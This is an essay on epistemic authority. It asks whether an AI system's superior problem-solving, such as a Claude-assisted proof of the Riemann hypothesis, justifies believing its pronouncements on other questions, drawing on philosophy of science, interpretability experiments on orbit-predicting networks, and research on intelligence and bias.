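# Intelligence and Authority over Truth: Whether Solving Problems Better Earns Deference

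## The claim and the meaning of its terms

A person has epistemic authority when their word is a good reason to believe something, as a doctor's or a teacher's can be. The concept belongs to social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that studies how people rely on others for what they believe. Most of the literature concerns human experts and the laypeople who consult them. Philosophers have recently begun to ask whether machines can have this authority too, because AI systems outperform people at a growing number of tasks. Many people conclude from this that whatever solves problems better than we do also has a better grasp of the truth, and that we ought to believe it, perhaps even about how to live. That conclusion combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

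AI's record is strongest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. Suppose a successor outperforms every living mathematician at every kind of mathematics. Someone asks it whether human life has a purpose, and it answers that life has none. Does its mathematical record give us any more reason to believe that answer?

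People believe the theorem because its proof has been checked. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, lists the checks. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it down, and several proof checkers, in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could now be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. So nobody had to take Claude's word for the result, or Alpöge's, and the same file would have passed the same checks if an unknown person had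 posted it.

Without such a check, a brilliant record has not been enough to earn deference, even in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI, which had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the month before, said that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, on a firm mathematical footing, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the five physicists who will decide whether to release it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first.

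There is no way to check a pronouncement on the purpose of life, and no agreed set of past answers to score it against. If the system gives an argument, its record of solving problems is a good reason to think that the steps follow from one another. But suppose it argues that a purpose requires a designer, that human life had no designer, and that life therefore has no purpose. The reasoning is valid, which is easy to confirm. The dispute is entirely about the premises, and skill at proving theorems about prime numbers does not settle either of them.

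People also extend credit to one another in this way. In *False Authorities*, the philosopher Christoph Jäger (2024) discusses a case from Emmalon Davis. Students at a Western university kept consulting Uma Narayan, an Indian professor, about Indian novels in English and goddess worship in South India. Neither was her subject, and she had not asked for the role. The students were mistaken to extend their justified trust in her to areas where they had no grounds for it.

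### Capability, expertise and authority

Capability is how well a person or system performs tasks that have a standard of success. A chess rating measures it, and so does the share of a system's proofs that a checker accepts. The definition does not involve belief, understanding or honesty. It also excludes tasks without a standard of success, so nobody can rank systems by how well they know the purpose of life.

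Expertise is knowledge and skill in a field above an absolute threshold. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) quotes the most influential account, Alvin Goldman's, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about the field than most people, and also has a very substantial number of true beliefs. Without the last condition, a person who knows two facts about viruses would count as a virologist on an island where nobody else has heard of them.

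Goldman's wording requires an expert to have beliefs, so whether machines can be experts is contentious. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, prefers to base authority on reliability and a superior position, so a system that detects tumours more accurately than doctors could qualify whether or not it believes anything. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by contrast, denies that high predictive accuracy can give a system genuine expertise. Lange argues that definitions requiring belief must be wrong because AI systems already seem so clearly to serve as authorities. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that they do, and it is hard to reconcile with Lange's own conclusion that few current systems would easily meet the conditions for authority.

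Epistemic authority, unlike expertise, is a relation. Lange adopts a definition from Jäger, in which a source A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S, in a field D, at a time t and relative to a goal G, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach G in D. This ability must also come from A actually being in a substantially more advanced position in D than S.

Because authority is relative to a person, somebody can have it without being an expert. In an example that Jäger borrows from Michel Croce, a grandmother can be her grandson's authority on how fish breathe, though no ichthyologist would consult her. Authority is also relative to a field, so the virologist has no special standing on plumbing. The field may be narrower than a whole discipline, since *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that authority has a finer-grained scope than expertise.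 Lange, who thinks that machines can be authorities, applies the same restriction to AI. Under Lange's rule, users should withhold deference (believing something because a source believes or says it) when a claim lies outside the system's validated domain. They would therefore not defer to the mathematical system's answer about life's purpose.

The goal matters because a source can be better for one purpose than for another. One scientist may hold more true beliefs in a field while a colleague understands it better. The Riemann proof gives mathematicians a truth, but according to International Business Times, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Time matters because a source can become unreliable. If a doctor whose advice was always sane prescribes 4,000 pills a day, her patients should stop treating her as their authority from then on.

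Jäger gives no threshold for how far ahead a source must be to count as an authority, but someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. High stakes can make a smaller lead significant. A very large lead creates a different problem, because experts rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that a novice cannot follow. A mind vastly superior to ours might therefore be a poor authority for us if it could not explain what it knew in terms we could understand.

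The definition also requires that the source be prepared to help. Jäger came to think even this too weak because of Larry Nassar, the American gymnastics team doctor who sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women under cover of treatment. Nassar probably had the medical knowledge, but he used it to deceive his patients about which procedures were appropriate. Jäger concludes that he was a genuine expert but a false authority for the people he deceived. The amended definition requires that the source reliably exercise its ability to help.

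The word "recognised" adds that S must correctly believe all this about A. It is better to treat that condition separately, because a source can be in a much better position than you without your knowing it. Without that condition, an epistemic authority is a source that is in a much better position than you on some subject and is able and willing to help you reach the truth about it.

### The thermometer and the umpire

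"Authority" also covers two different powers. A thermometer has evidential authority, meaning that it is a reliable sign of what is true. Its reading depends on the room's temperature, and a wrong reading does not change that temperature. An umpire has constitutive authority, the power to make something so by declaring it. When the umpire calls a batter out, the batter is out. Film may later show that the umpire misjudged where the ball went, and the call cannot change where it went, but the batter is still out unless the rules provide for a review.

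Instruments have epistemic authority only in a weak sense. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually treat calculators, clocks and measuring instruments as authorities in the way they treat doctors, although many now treat generative AI that way for summarising patient consultations or assessing job applications. Jäger allows that we speak of instruments, theories and traditions as having authority, but suggests that the authority of persons is more fundamental because persons produce the rest. Even so, the thermometer is the right model for what capability can give a source. Better performance can make a source a more reliable sign of the truth, but cannot give the source an umpire's authority. A spectator with sharper eyes than the umpire still cannot call a player out, because the umpire's power comes from the rules and an appointment.

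The difference matters to the question of life's purpose. If there is a fact about whether life has a purpose, the mathematical system's answer is at best evidence of that fact. If people instead give their lives a purpose by adopting one, a machine's theorems are irrelevant, because only the declaration of the person living the life counts.

Offices sometimes go to those who know most. In Jäger's example, the head of a fire department holds executive authority because of her superior knowledge of fires, but somebody still had to appoint her. The philosopher David Estlund calls overlooking this the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the idea to artificial superintelligence, arguing that superior knowledge does not automatically confer legitimate authority.

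### Surpassing others and escaping limits

People who expect machines to be the final authority on what is true often describe them as transcending human thought. "Transcend" may only mean "surpass", as one runner surpasses another. That sense compares machines with other minds and leaves open what limits the machines have.

"Transcendence" can also mean being outside the limits of every finite mind. A finite mind has only part of the evidence, can carry out only so many steps of computation, and sees the world from some position within it. The word has this meaning here, without which it would add nothing to "greater ability".

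In religion, the transcendent is what lies entirely beyond the created world, as theists hold that God does. Believers who accept God's word about the purpose of life usually do so because they think of God as the maker of human life, not because God is extremely good at solving problems. A maker's intention may settle what a thing is for, which would give God something close to constitutive authority. Surpassing other people, by however much, does not confer that authority.

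An interview in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* shows how easily surpassing turns into escaping. Claude had apparently just settled Valiant's hypothesis, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since 1979, and the computer scientist Amnon Shashua remarked that a human mathematician would never have thought of the tools it chose. He compared the moment with the victories of DeepMind's program at the board game Go, whose moves people had called "out of this world". Shashua's own gloss on that phrase is modest: moves that a human being would not have made. So far this is surpassing. But he also calls the moves "alien", and under a headline about superintelligence the vocabulary suggests a mind that works free of our conditions. "No human thought of it" has become "no human could think of it", and from there it is a short way to a mind without limits. Nothing in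 the example supports the last part. The Go program was a finite machine choosing among points on a board, and Claude set out its argument in a 70-page article for people to read. (Some critics hold that the "super" in superintelligence lies wholly in the equipment, in speed and memory.)

### The inference, step by step

With these terms the popular inference can be written out. Let M be the system.

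1. M performs better than any human at tasks that have a standard of success.
2. M's beliefs about the subjects of those tasks are more often true than ours.
3. M's beliefs are more often true than ours in every field.
4. M is free of the limits of evidence, computation and viewpoint that bind finite minds.
5. M says what it believes.
6. We should believe what M says.
7. We can recognise that M is a source of this kind.
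8. M may settle moral questions and decide what we are to do.

No claim on the list follows from the ones above it by logic alone. The first is true of a pocket calculator when it comes to arithmetic, but hardly anyone thinks a calculator has beliefs. Nassar knew medicine but did not say what he believed.

The case for deference also does not need every line. Ordinary deference does not require freedom from finite limits, since a patient has good reason to believe a doctor who has them. That freedom would add finality, because no later evidence could then count against M's word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference says that we should defer to a superintelligence wherever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true. This argument goes almost directly from the third claim to the sixth. Recognition is the seventh claim, but in practice it has to come first,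 because someone who cannot tell which judge is better cannot use the advice to believe the better one.

Modest doubts about each claim add up. If the first claim is true and each of the other seven is 90 per cent likely given all those before it, the chance that all eight are true is about 48 per cent.

A gap between two claims means that the earlier can be true while the later is false, but capability may still be evidence. An answer is evidence for a hypothesis if the source is more likely to give it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that evidence. Suppose M calls a conjecture true 99 times in 100 when it is true and once in 100 when it is false. The ratio is 99, and a listener who began at even odds should end up 99 per cent confident. Now suppose M denies that life has a purpose with probability 0.65 if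 life has none and 0.60 if it has one, perhaps because the denial mostly reflects the books M learned from. The ratio is about 1.08, and the same listener should move from 50 per cent to 52. The ratio for mathematics can be estimated by scoring M's past answers against independently established ones. Nobody has such a record for the purpose of life, and whether the ratio there is nearer to 1.08 or to 99 depends on how far M's success reflects true belief, how far that carries over to other fields, and whether M says what it believes.

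## Whether success at tasks shows true belief or understanding

The second claim, that M's beliefs about the subjects of its tasks are more often true than ours, seems to follow from the first. Success needs explaining, and truth is often the best explanation. Suppose a woman in a strange city leads you by the shortest way to the station and then to a bakery in a back street. You conclude that she knows the city, though she may have guessed at every corner. Philosophers of science apply the same reasoning to theories and call it the no-miracles argument. The name comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realism here is the view that our best scientific theories are at least roughly true, including what they claim about things nobody can observe.

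Success is most persuasive as evidence when a theory predicts something it was not built to fit. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a prize competition. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel were right, a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot. That would be a remarkable coincidence if light did not behave like a wave. For the same reason, a machine's success on questions absent from its training data counts for more than success on questions it could have memorised.

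Even so, a theory can pass a test that false theories rarely pass and still probably be false. Suppose that one in a thousand candidate theories is true, that the true one is certain to pass, and that each false one has a 1 per cent chance of passing. About ten false theories will then pass alongside the true one, so a theory that has passed has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true. Passing multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 100, but those odds started at 1 to 999. Colin Howson and other critics object that the no-miracles argument leaves out the starting odds. Realists reply that scientists start from background theories that have already passed tests, so the share of true candidates should be higher than if they drew theories at random. Nobody can count the candidates, so the history of science is the best available evidence on how often false theories succeed.

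### False theories that worked

Larry Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981) lists theories that worked well by the standards of their day but were centred on things that do not exist. These include the crystalline spheres that medieval astronomers thought carried the planets, the fluid called caloric that chemists identified with heat, and the ether in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Realists have shortened the list by setting a stricter standard for success. They exclude the theory that health depends on four bodily humours, for instance, because it made few predictions that anyone could check. But they cannot exclude the ether that way, because Fresnel's theory, which treated light as waves in the ether, correctly predicted the bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow.

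Ptolemy's astronomy shows how a false theory can succeed. Ptolemy, who wrote in Alexandria around the year 150, held that the Earth stands still. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it stops, moves backward for some ten weeks and then resumes its course. To explain this, Ptolemy put Mars on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a large circle, the deferent. On the inner side of the small circle, Mars moves backward faster than the centre moves forward, so from the Earth it appears to reverse. Further adjustments accounted for the planet's changing speed. Astronomers calculated planetary positions in this way for some fourteen centuries.

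Ptolemy's model of Mars worked because its two circles describe something real. If **p** is an arrow from the Sun to Mars and **e** is an arrow from the Sun to the Earth, then Mars, seen from the Earth, lies in the direction **p** − **e**, which you reach by following **p** and then following **e** backward. The arrow **p** turns once in a Martian year, and **e** turns once in an Earth year. Ptolemy's deferent corresponds to **p**, and his epicycle corresponds to −**e**. He gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 units and the deferent a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The Earth's average distance from the Sun is 0.656 times that of Mars. Ptolemy had found the relative size of the Earth's orbit to within half a per cent, even though he denied that the Earth orbited at all.

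Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answer Laudan by arguing that only the parts of a theory responsible for its success need to be true. For example, Ptolemy's predictions depended on combining two circular motions with the right sizes and periods, and modern astronomy keeps that combination. His assumption that the Earth is motionless contributed nothing to the predictions. Fresnel's equations for reflected light also survive in modern physics, although physicists have abandoned the ether.

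Kyle Stanford objects that realists make this division with hindsight, crediting a theory's success to the parts that later scientists kept. Ptolemy had physical arguments for a motionless Earth and would not have agreed that his theory could do without it. His theory of the Moon shows how hard it was to tell at the time which parts of a theory were responsible for its success. It predicted the Moon's direction well but was badly wrong about its distance. To get the direction right at half moon, Ptolemy used a mechanism that also changed the distance from about 64 Earth radii to about 34. The Moon should therefore look nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, and anyone can see that it does not.

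The realist reply therefore supports less than M's admirers need. If M predicts well, we have reason to trust its predictions and to think that something in its workings corresponds to whatever the predictions depend on, but not yet the same reason to believe its account of why they come true.

### Selection for useful behaviour

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen offered an explanation of scientific success that does not mention truth. He argued that current theories succeed because scientists have discarded the ones that failed, just as mice run from cats because the mice that did not run were killed. The same explanation fits a neural network, whose training adjusts millions of numbers until its predictions come out right, however it reaches them. Auditions explain why all of an orchestra's violinists play well, but not why any particular one does. Selection likewise explains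 why the theories we still have are successful, but not what made Fresnel's theory succeed in a case nobody had tried.

Alvin Plantinga raised a similar problem for human minds in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Natural selection acts on an animal's behavior, and on its beliefs only through their effect on behavior. Behavior depends on both beliefs and desires, so a false belief can produce the right action if the desire is odd enough. Plantinga imagines Paul, an early human who would love to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever Paul sees one, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for a better prospect, so he survives as well as someone who fears tigers.

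Plantinga argues that if useful behaviour doesn't show that the beliefs behind it are true, perhaps any given belief is as likely to be false as true. If someone had 1,000 independent beliefs like this, the probability that at least three-quarters were true would be less than 10⁻⁵⁸. He concludes that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including naturalism. Plantinga does not think human minds are unreliable, because he believes God meant them to find the truth.

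The usual reply is that behaviour is generally useful because the beliefs behind it are true. Paul's mistake saves him when he meets a tiger, but he also has to keep his children away from tigers, recognise their tracks and decide where to sleep. If he relied on false beliefs, each of these tasks would require another one that happened to fit another strange desire. The belief that tigers kill people helps with all of them, and still helps when his desires change. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober added in 1998 that selection can act only on variants that actually arise. We can describe a brain full of luckily matched errors, but that does not show that any ancestor had one. The calculation also requires beliefs to be independent of one another, and they are not, because the same eyes and memory produce thousands of them.

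This reply is convincing about tigers, but it has exceptions. Suppose that being caught is a thousand times as bad for an animal as the effort of running away. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a tiger is above one in a thousand, so an animal that takes every rustle in the grass for a tiger could be wrong 499 times in 500 and still benefit. The reply also gives little support to beliefs that made no difference to survival, such as beliefs about whether the universe is infinite. Both exceptions apply to trained machines. If M has to answer many varied questions about a subject, and training penalises every kind of error, an accurate picture of the subject is a likely explanation of its success. Where training penalised only some errors, or never tested the answers, we cannot tell from M's success elsewhere what it has learned.

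### If truth is what inquiry would settle on

All of this assumes that truth does not depend on what anyone concludes. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it fits the facts, whether or not anyone could find out. For example, Ptolemy either sneezed on the morning of his twentieth birthday or he did not, even though no evidence survives to show which.

In 1878, Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, defined truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is bound to agree in the end. Hilary Putnam defended a related view in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), after he had left his early realism and before he moved back toward it. He held that a true statement is one we would be rational to accept under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which physicists can approach but never reach.

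The choice between these accounts matters when we imagine a perfect inquirer, one that has all the evidence anyone could gather and has followed every argument to its end without a mistake. If truth is correspondence to fact, the inquirer could still be wrong, since all the available evidence might be misleading. It could not be wrong if Peirce or Putnam is right, because truth would consist in what such an inquirer would accept. Its verdicts then begin to resemble an umpire's calls, except that it must reach them by following the evidence and would lose its standing as a perfect inquirer if it made one up.

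Someone who wants M to be the final authority might find Peirce's account attractive for this reason, but the account favours only the ideal inquirer, and M is merely the best inquirer there is. Ptolemy may well have been the best astronomer alive in the year 150. On Peirce's account, his opinion that the Earth stands still was false even then, because further investigation led people to give it up and nobody expects them to go back. M's opinions are likewise true only if inquiry, taken as far as it could go, would uphold them, and being ahead of everyone else today does not guarantee that.

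Ptolemy's sneeze widens the gap. A follower of Peirce must either deny that there is any truth about the sneeze or stretch "ideal conditions" to include having been in the room. The more these conditions include, the further a machine built today, with today's records, is from meeting them.

### A network that predicted orbits

Historians can ask which parts of Ptolemy's theory made its predictions succeed, but they cannot run the experiment again. With a neural network, researchers can choose the true law themselves and test whether a successful predictor has learned it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote each as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, to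 predict the next position from earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. Its training data contained no forces, masses or equations.

The model predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit) on solar systems outside its training data. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

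Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would be, because he had found that they move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned this force law as well as the orbits.

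Their test assumed that what a learner already understands affects how it generalises from a few examples. A student who understands Newton's mechanics knows that everything about an orbit follows from its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each for training the network to predict a simple quantity calculated from that state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each one and looked at its answers for new orbits. If the network had organised what it learned around the Newtonian state, its copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

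The researchers also tested whether the network had learned the force itself. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. Three did not contain the distance between planet and sun, and in one of these the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers instead gave the true states to a very simple method that bases each answer on the two most similar known cases, the search found Newton's law every time.

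One objection to this test is that the network could hardly have learned the strength of the force on a planet from positions alone, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this when they searched for formulas by including two true force values from every system in the test, so that only the effect of distance remained to be worked out within each system.

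The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network had learned anything false. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses described their paths exactly, and a network that had learned only the ellipses could have predicted them perfectly. The same researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had learned about as much of the board as its task required.

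Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to a choice in the original design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only roughly restored the bins' order. The network represented a circular orbit internally as a fuzzy cloud of points, and without accurate positions it could hardly have computed the distance that Newton's law requires.

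When Liu and colleagues supplied plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, the outcome depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they could read the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The networks with the longer memory predicted better, so anyone choosing by predictive success would have picked a network that represented Kepler's ellipses more accurately than Newton's forces.

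That result is striking for anyone who infers deeper understanding from better performance, though it comes from one artificial problem. Reading a quantity off a network's activity also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues had preferred to test behaviour. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian networks perform better in unfamiliar situations, because a law of force applies even to cases unlike any past orbit, but they did not show this.

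### What the orbits leave open about larger models

Unlike a network trained only on lists of positions, a large language model was trained on text that includes physics textbooks, and it can state Newton's law on request. Its size and wider training may also have given it a better grasp of mechanics, and the orbit experiment cannot rule that out.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models of the time (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They could not retrain these models, and the full test would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller one. For each of five simulated solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the true force at ten of them, and had to supply the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. But the instructions did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model could fail because it did not guess what they were.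 Five solar systems are also very few, and all three companies have since released stronger models. The trial still suggests that a model can recite a law without recognising where it applies.

Some critics think no experiment of this kind could show that a language model believes or understands anything. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models of any size form beliefs or models of the world. They describe text generation as a random walk in which the model, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and picks one. They think nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones. On this view, more data and larger networks improve the probabilities without bringing the system closer to knowing something.

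This argument infers too much about what a model contains from how it picks words. The random walk describes only what happens after the network has calculated the probabilities, and that calculation might include a model of the subject. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained also only predicted what comes next, yet their internal activity encoded the dimensions of an ellipse. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given language model has something comparable for medicine or economics, and the answer may differ between subjects.

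### Whether an authority must understand

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority if its predictions are reliable but it does not understand why they come true. *Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, starts from virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs by the intellectual abilities that produce them. Expertise on this approach requires understanding, and the paper argues that AI systems neither have understanding nor display the abilities that go with it. It therefore rejects the view that people have a duty to rely on a system just because its predictions are highly accurate. *New Publication*, IBME's announcement of the paper, adds that the conclusion covers large language models and that AI can hold at most a "weak" authority, in certain contexts.

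Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority, and that the hybrid is what deserves our trust. A radiologist who knows that her program tends to mistake old scars for tumours would be a good example. The proposal is harder to apply when the machine's work is beyond its user's understanding. If Claude has no understanding, neither it nor Alpöge understood the steps of the Riemann proof that were beyond him.

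Whether expertise requires understanding is also debatable. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce identifies experts by their ability to advance their discipline and rejects definitions based on what they can tell laypeople. A system that proves an important conjecture has advanced mathematics, so anyone who accepts this test but denies that machines can be experts has to explain why the advance must come from a mind that understands it. One answer is that a discipline aims at understanding as well as new truths. That may be true, but human mathematicians can gain understanding from a proof even if a machine produced it.

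Rico Hauswald, as described in Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), avoids the question by defining authority by its function. The usual definition requires an authority to have superior beliefs or knowledge and to pass them on by testimony. Hauswald observes that people also defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify. He proposes that a thing is an epistemic authority on a statement if facts about the thing indicate the statement's truth strongly enough that we should adopt the attitude they suggest. An accurate AI system can meet this condition whatever goes on inside it.

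Bell objects that the definition is too broad. A tree's rings strongly indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it, and authority would mean only reliability. The objection is fair as a point about the word "authority", because tree rings have evidential authority, as thermometers do, but cannot respond to your question or adjust an answer to what you already know. It weakens Hauswald's practical point less, because someone who wants to know the tree's age should still believe what the rings indicate. Bell suspects that there may be no fact about what an epistemic authority really is, only various possible definitions. He prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, and to drop the comparison wherever a difference between the two affects the question.

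A similar dispute concerns whether AI systems resemble human experts or scientific instruments. Boisseau argued in 2026 against the popular analogy with experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They conclude that Boisseau's objections do not defeat the analogy. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something may be both an instrument and an expert. Programs that read chest X-rays make this plausible. A hospital can test one on cases with a known diagnosis, as it would test any instrument, and the program then makes the kind of judgement that used to require a specialist.

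For many purposes, testing a network's results is enough to justify relying on it. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that opaque networks create a special difficulty for science, because researchers who cannot follow a piece of work usually trust a colleague who understands it, and there may be no colleague who understands these networks. *Of opaque oracles* answers with the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory, and a good record justifies relying on the program even if nobody can say how it arrived at a particular shape.

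Authority is relative to a goal, and keeping this in mind resolves much of the disagreement. The orbit network is an excellent authority on where a simulated planet will be next week, but it can't explain why the planet goes there, and it would mislead anyone who relied on it to learn about the force. Understanding matters more as questions differ more from the cases on which people have tested the source, because a source that understands its subject has some chance of noticing when its usual method no longer applies. A biologist who doubts a prediction about a protein can test it in the laboratory. Nobody can test M's denial that life has a purpose in this way, so any reason to believe it must come from M's explanation.

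## Whether ability in one field carries over to others

The third claim is that M's beliefs are more often true than ours in every field. M's record in mathematics supports this claim only if ability in one field carries over to others. Among people it often does. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their skill at telling musical pitches apart. Boys who did well in one tended to do well in the rest. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have an exact linear relation and rise together. Spearman's correlations ranged from 0.40, between pitch and music, to 0.83, between classics and French.

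Psychologists have found the same pattern ever since, in tests of vocabulary, memory, number series and the mental rotation of shapes. They call what the tests have in common the g factor, for "general". It is a statistical summary, roughly the single number that best predicts a person's scores on all the tests, and it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a varied set of tests. It also predicts school grades and performance at work. A brilliant mathematician is therefore likely to learn law or chemistry faster than most people would.

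A correlation between abilities in two fields describes a population and leaves much uncertain about any one person. Suppose that scores in both fields follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, and that someone scores three standard deviations above average in the first field, as about one person in 740 does. The best forecast for their score in the second field is 1.5 standard deviations above average, higher than about 93 per cent of people. But they have only about a 4 per cent chance of being as outstanding in the second field as in the first, and about the same chance of being below average. The forecast also assumes that everyone takes the second test on equal terms. If the second field is cardiology and they have never studied it, an ordinary cardiologist knows far more about it.

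The correlation could also arise without a single ability behind all the scores. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on a different sample of many small, independent abilities, because any two samples would overlap. If he was right, how well a skill carries over depends on how much the old and new tasks share, and high scores on a dozen tests are weak evidence of ability at a task that shares almost nothing with them.

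### Intelligence and one's own opinions

Intelligence does not seem to help people judge their own opinions fairly. In a study published in 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common reasoning errors to 482 American undergraduates, including anchoring, which is letting an arbitrary number sway an estimate. They asked the students how prone they and the average student were to each error. The students mostly thought that others were worse, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests did not have smaller blind spots, and if anything theirs were larger.

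The abler students might have been right about themselves. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, which reports two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. In the first, participants rated the average respondent's bias at 4.73 on a seven-point scale and their own at 4.20. In both experiments, people who did better on a reasoning test had larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in blind spot size. In the second experiment, the researchers also used tasks to measure six of the biases directly. The abler participants were less prone to three of them, including anchoring. But people with larger blind spots were less biased on only one task, so they were probably not reporting an advantage they had noticed in themselves.

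Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from the questionnaire. It tells participants that people in general have a certain bias, but nothing about themselves in particular. When it then asks whether the average person has the bias, a cooperative participant agrees. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues also found in 2015 that the blind spot had no link with verbal test scores and was slightly smaller in people with higher mathematics scores. The evidence that intelligence makes people blinder to their own biases is therefore weak, and so is the evidence that it removes the blind spot.

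Research on myside bias, the habit of favouring arguments for what one already believes, has produced a similar result. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report in a review that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one experiment, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the more intelligent participants were just as one-sided as the rest.

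More alarmingly, ability may make people better at defending what they want to believe. In a 2013 study, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. About 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, against 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm, although the large number who improved with it makes it look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the correct answer pleased liberals in one version of the gun problem and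 conservatives in the other.

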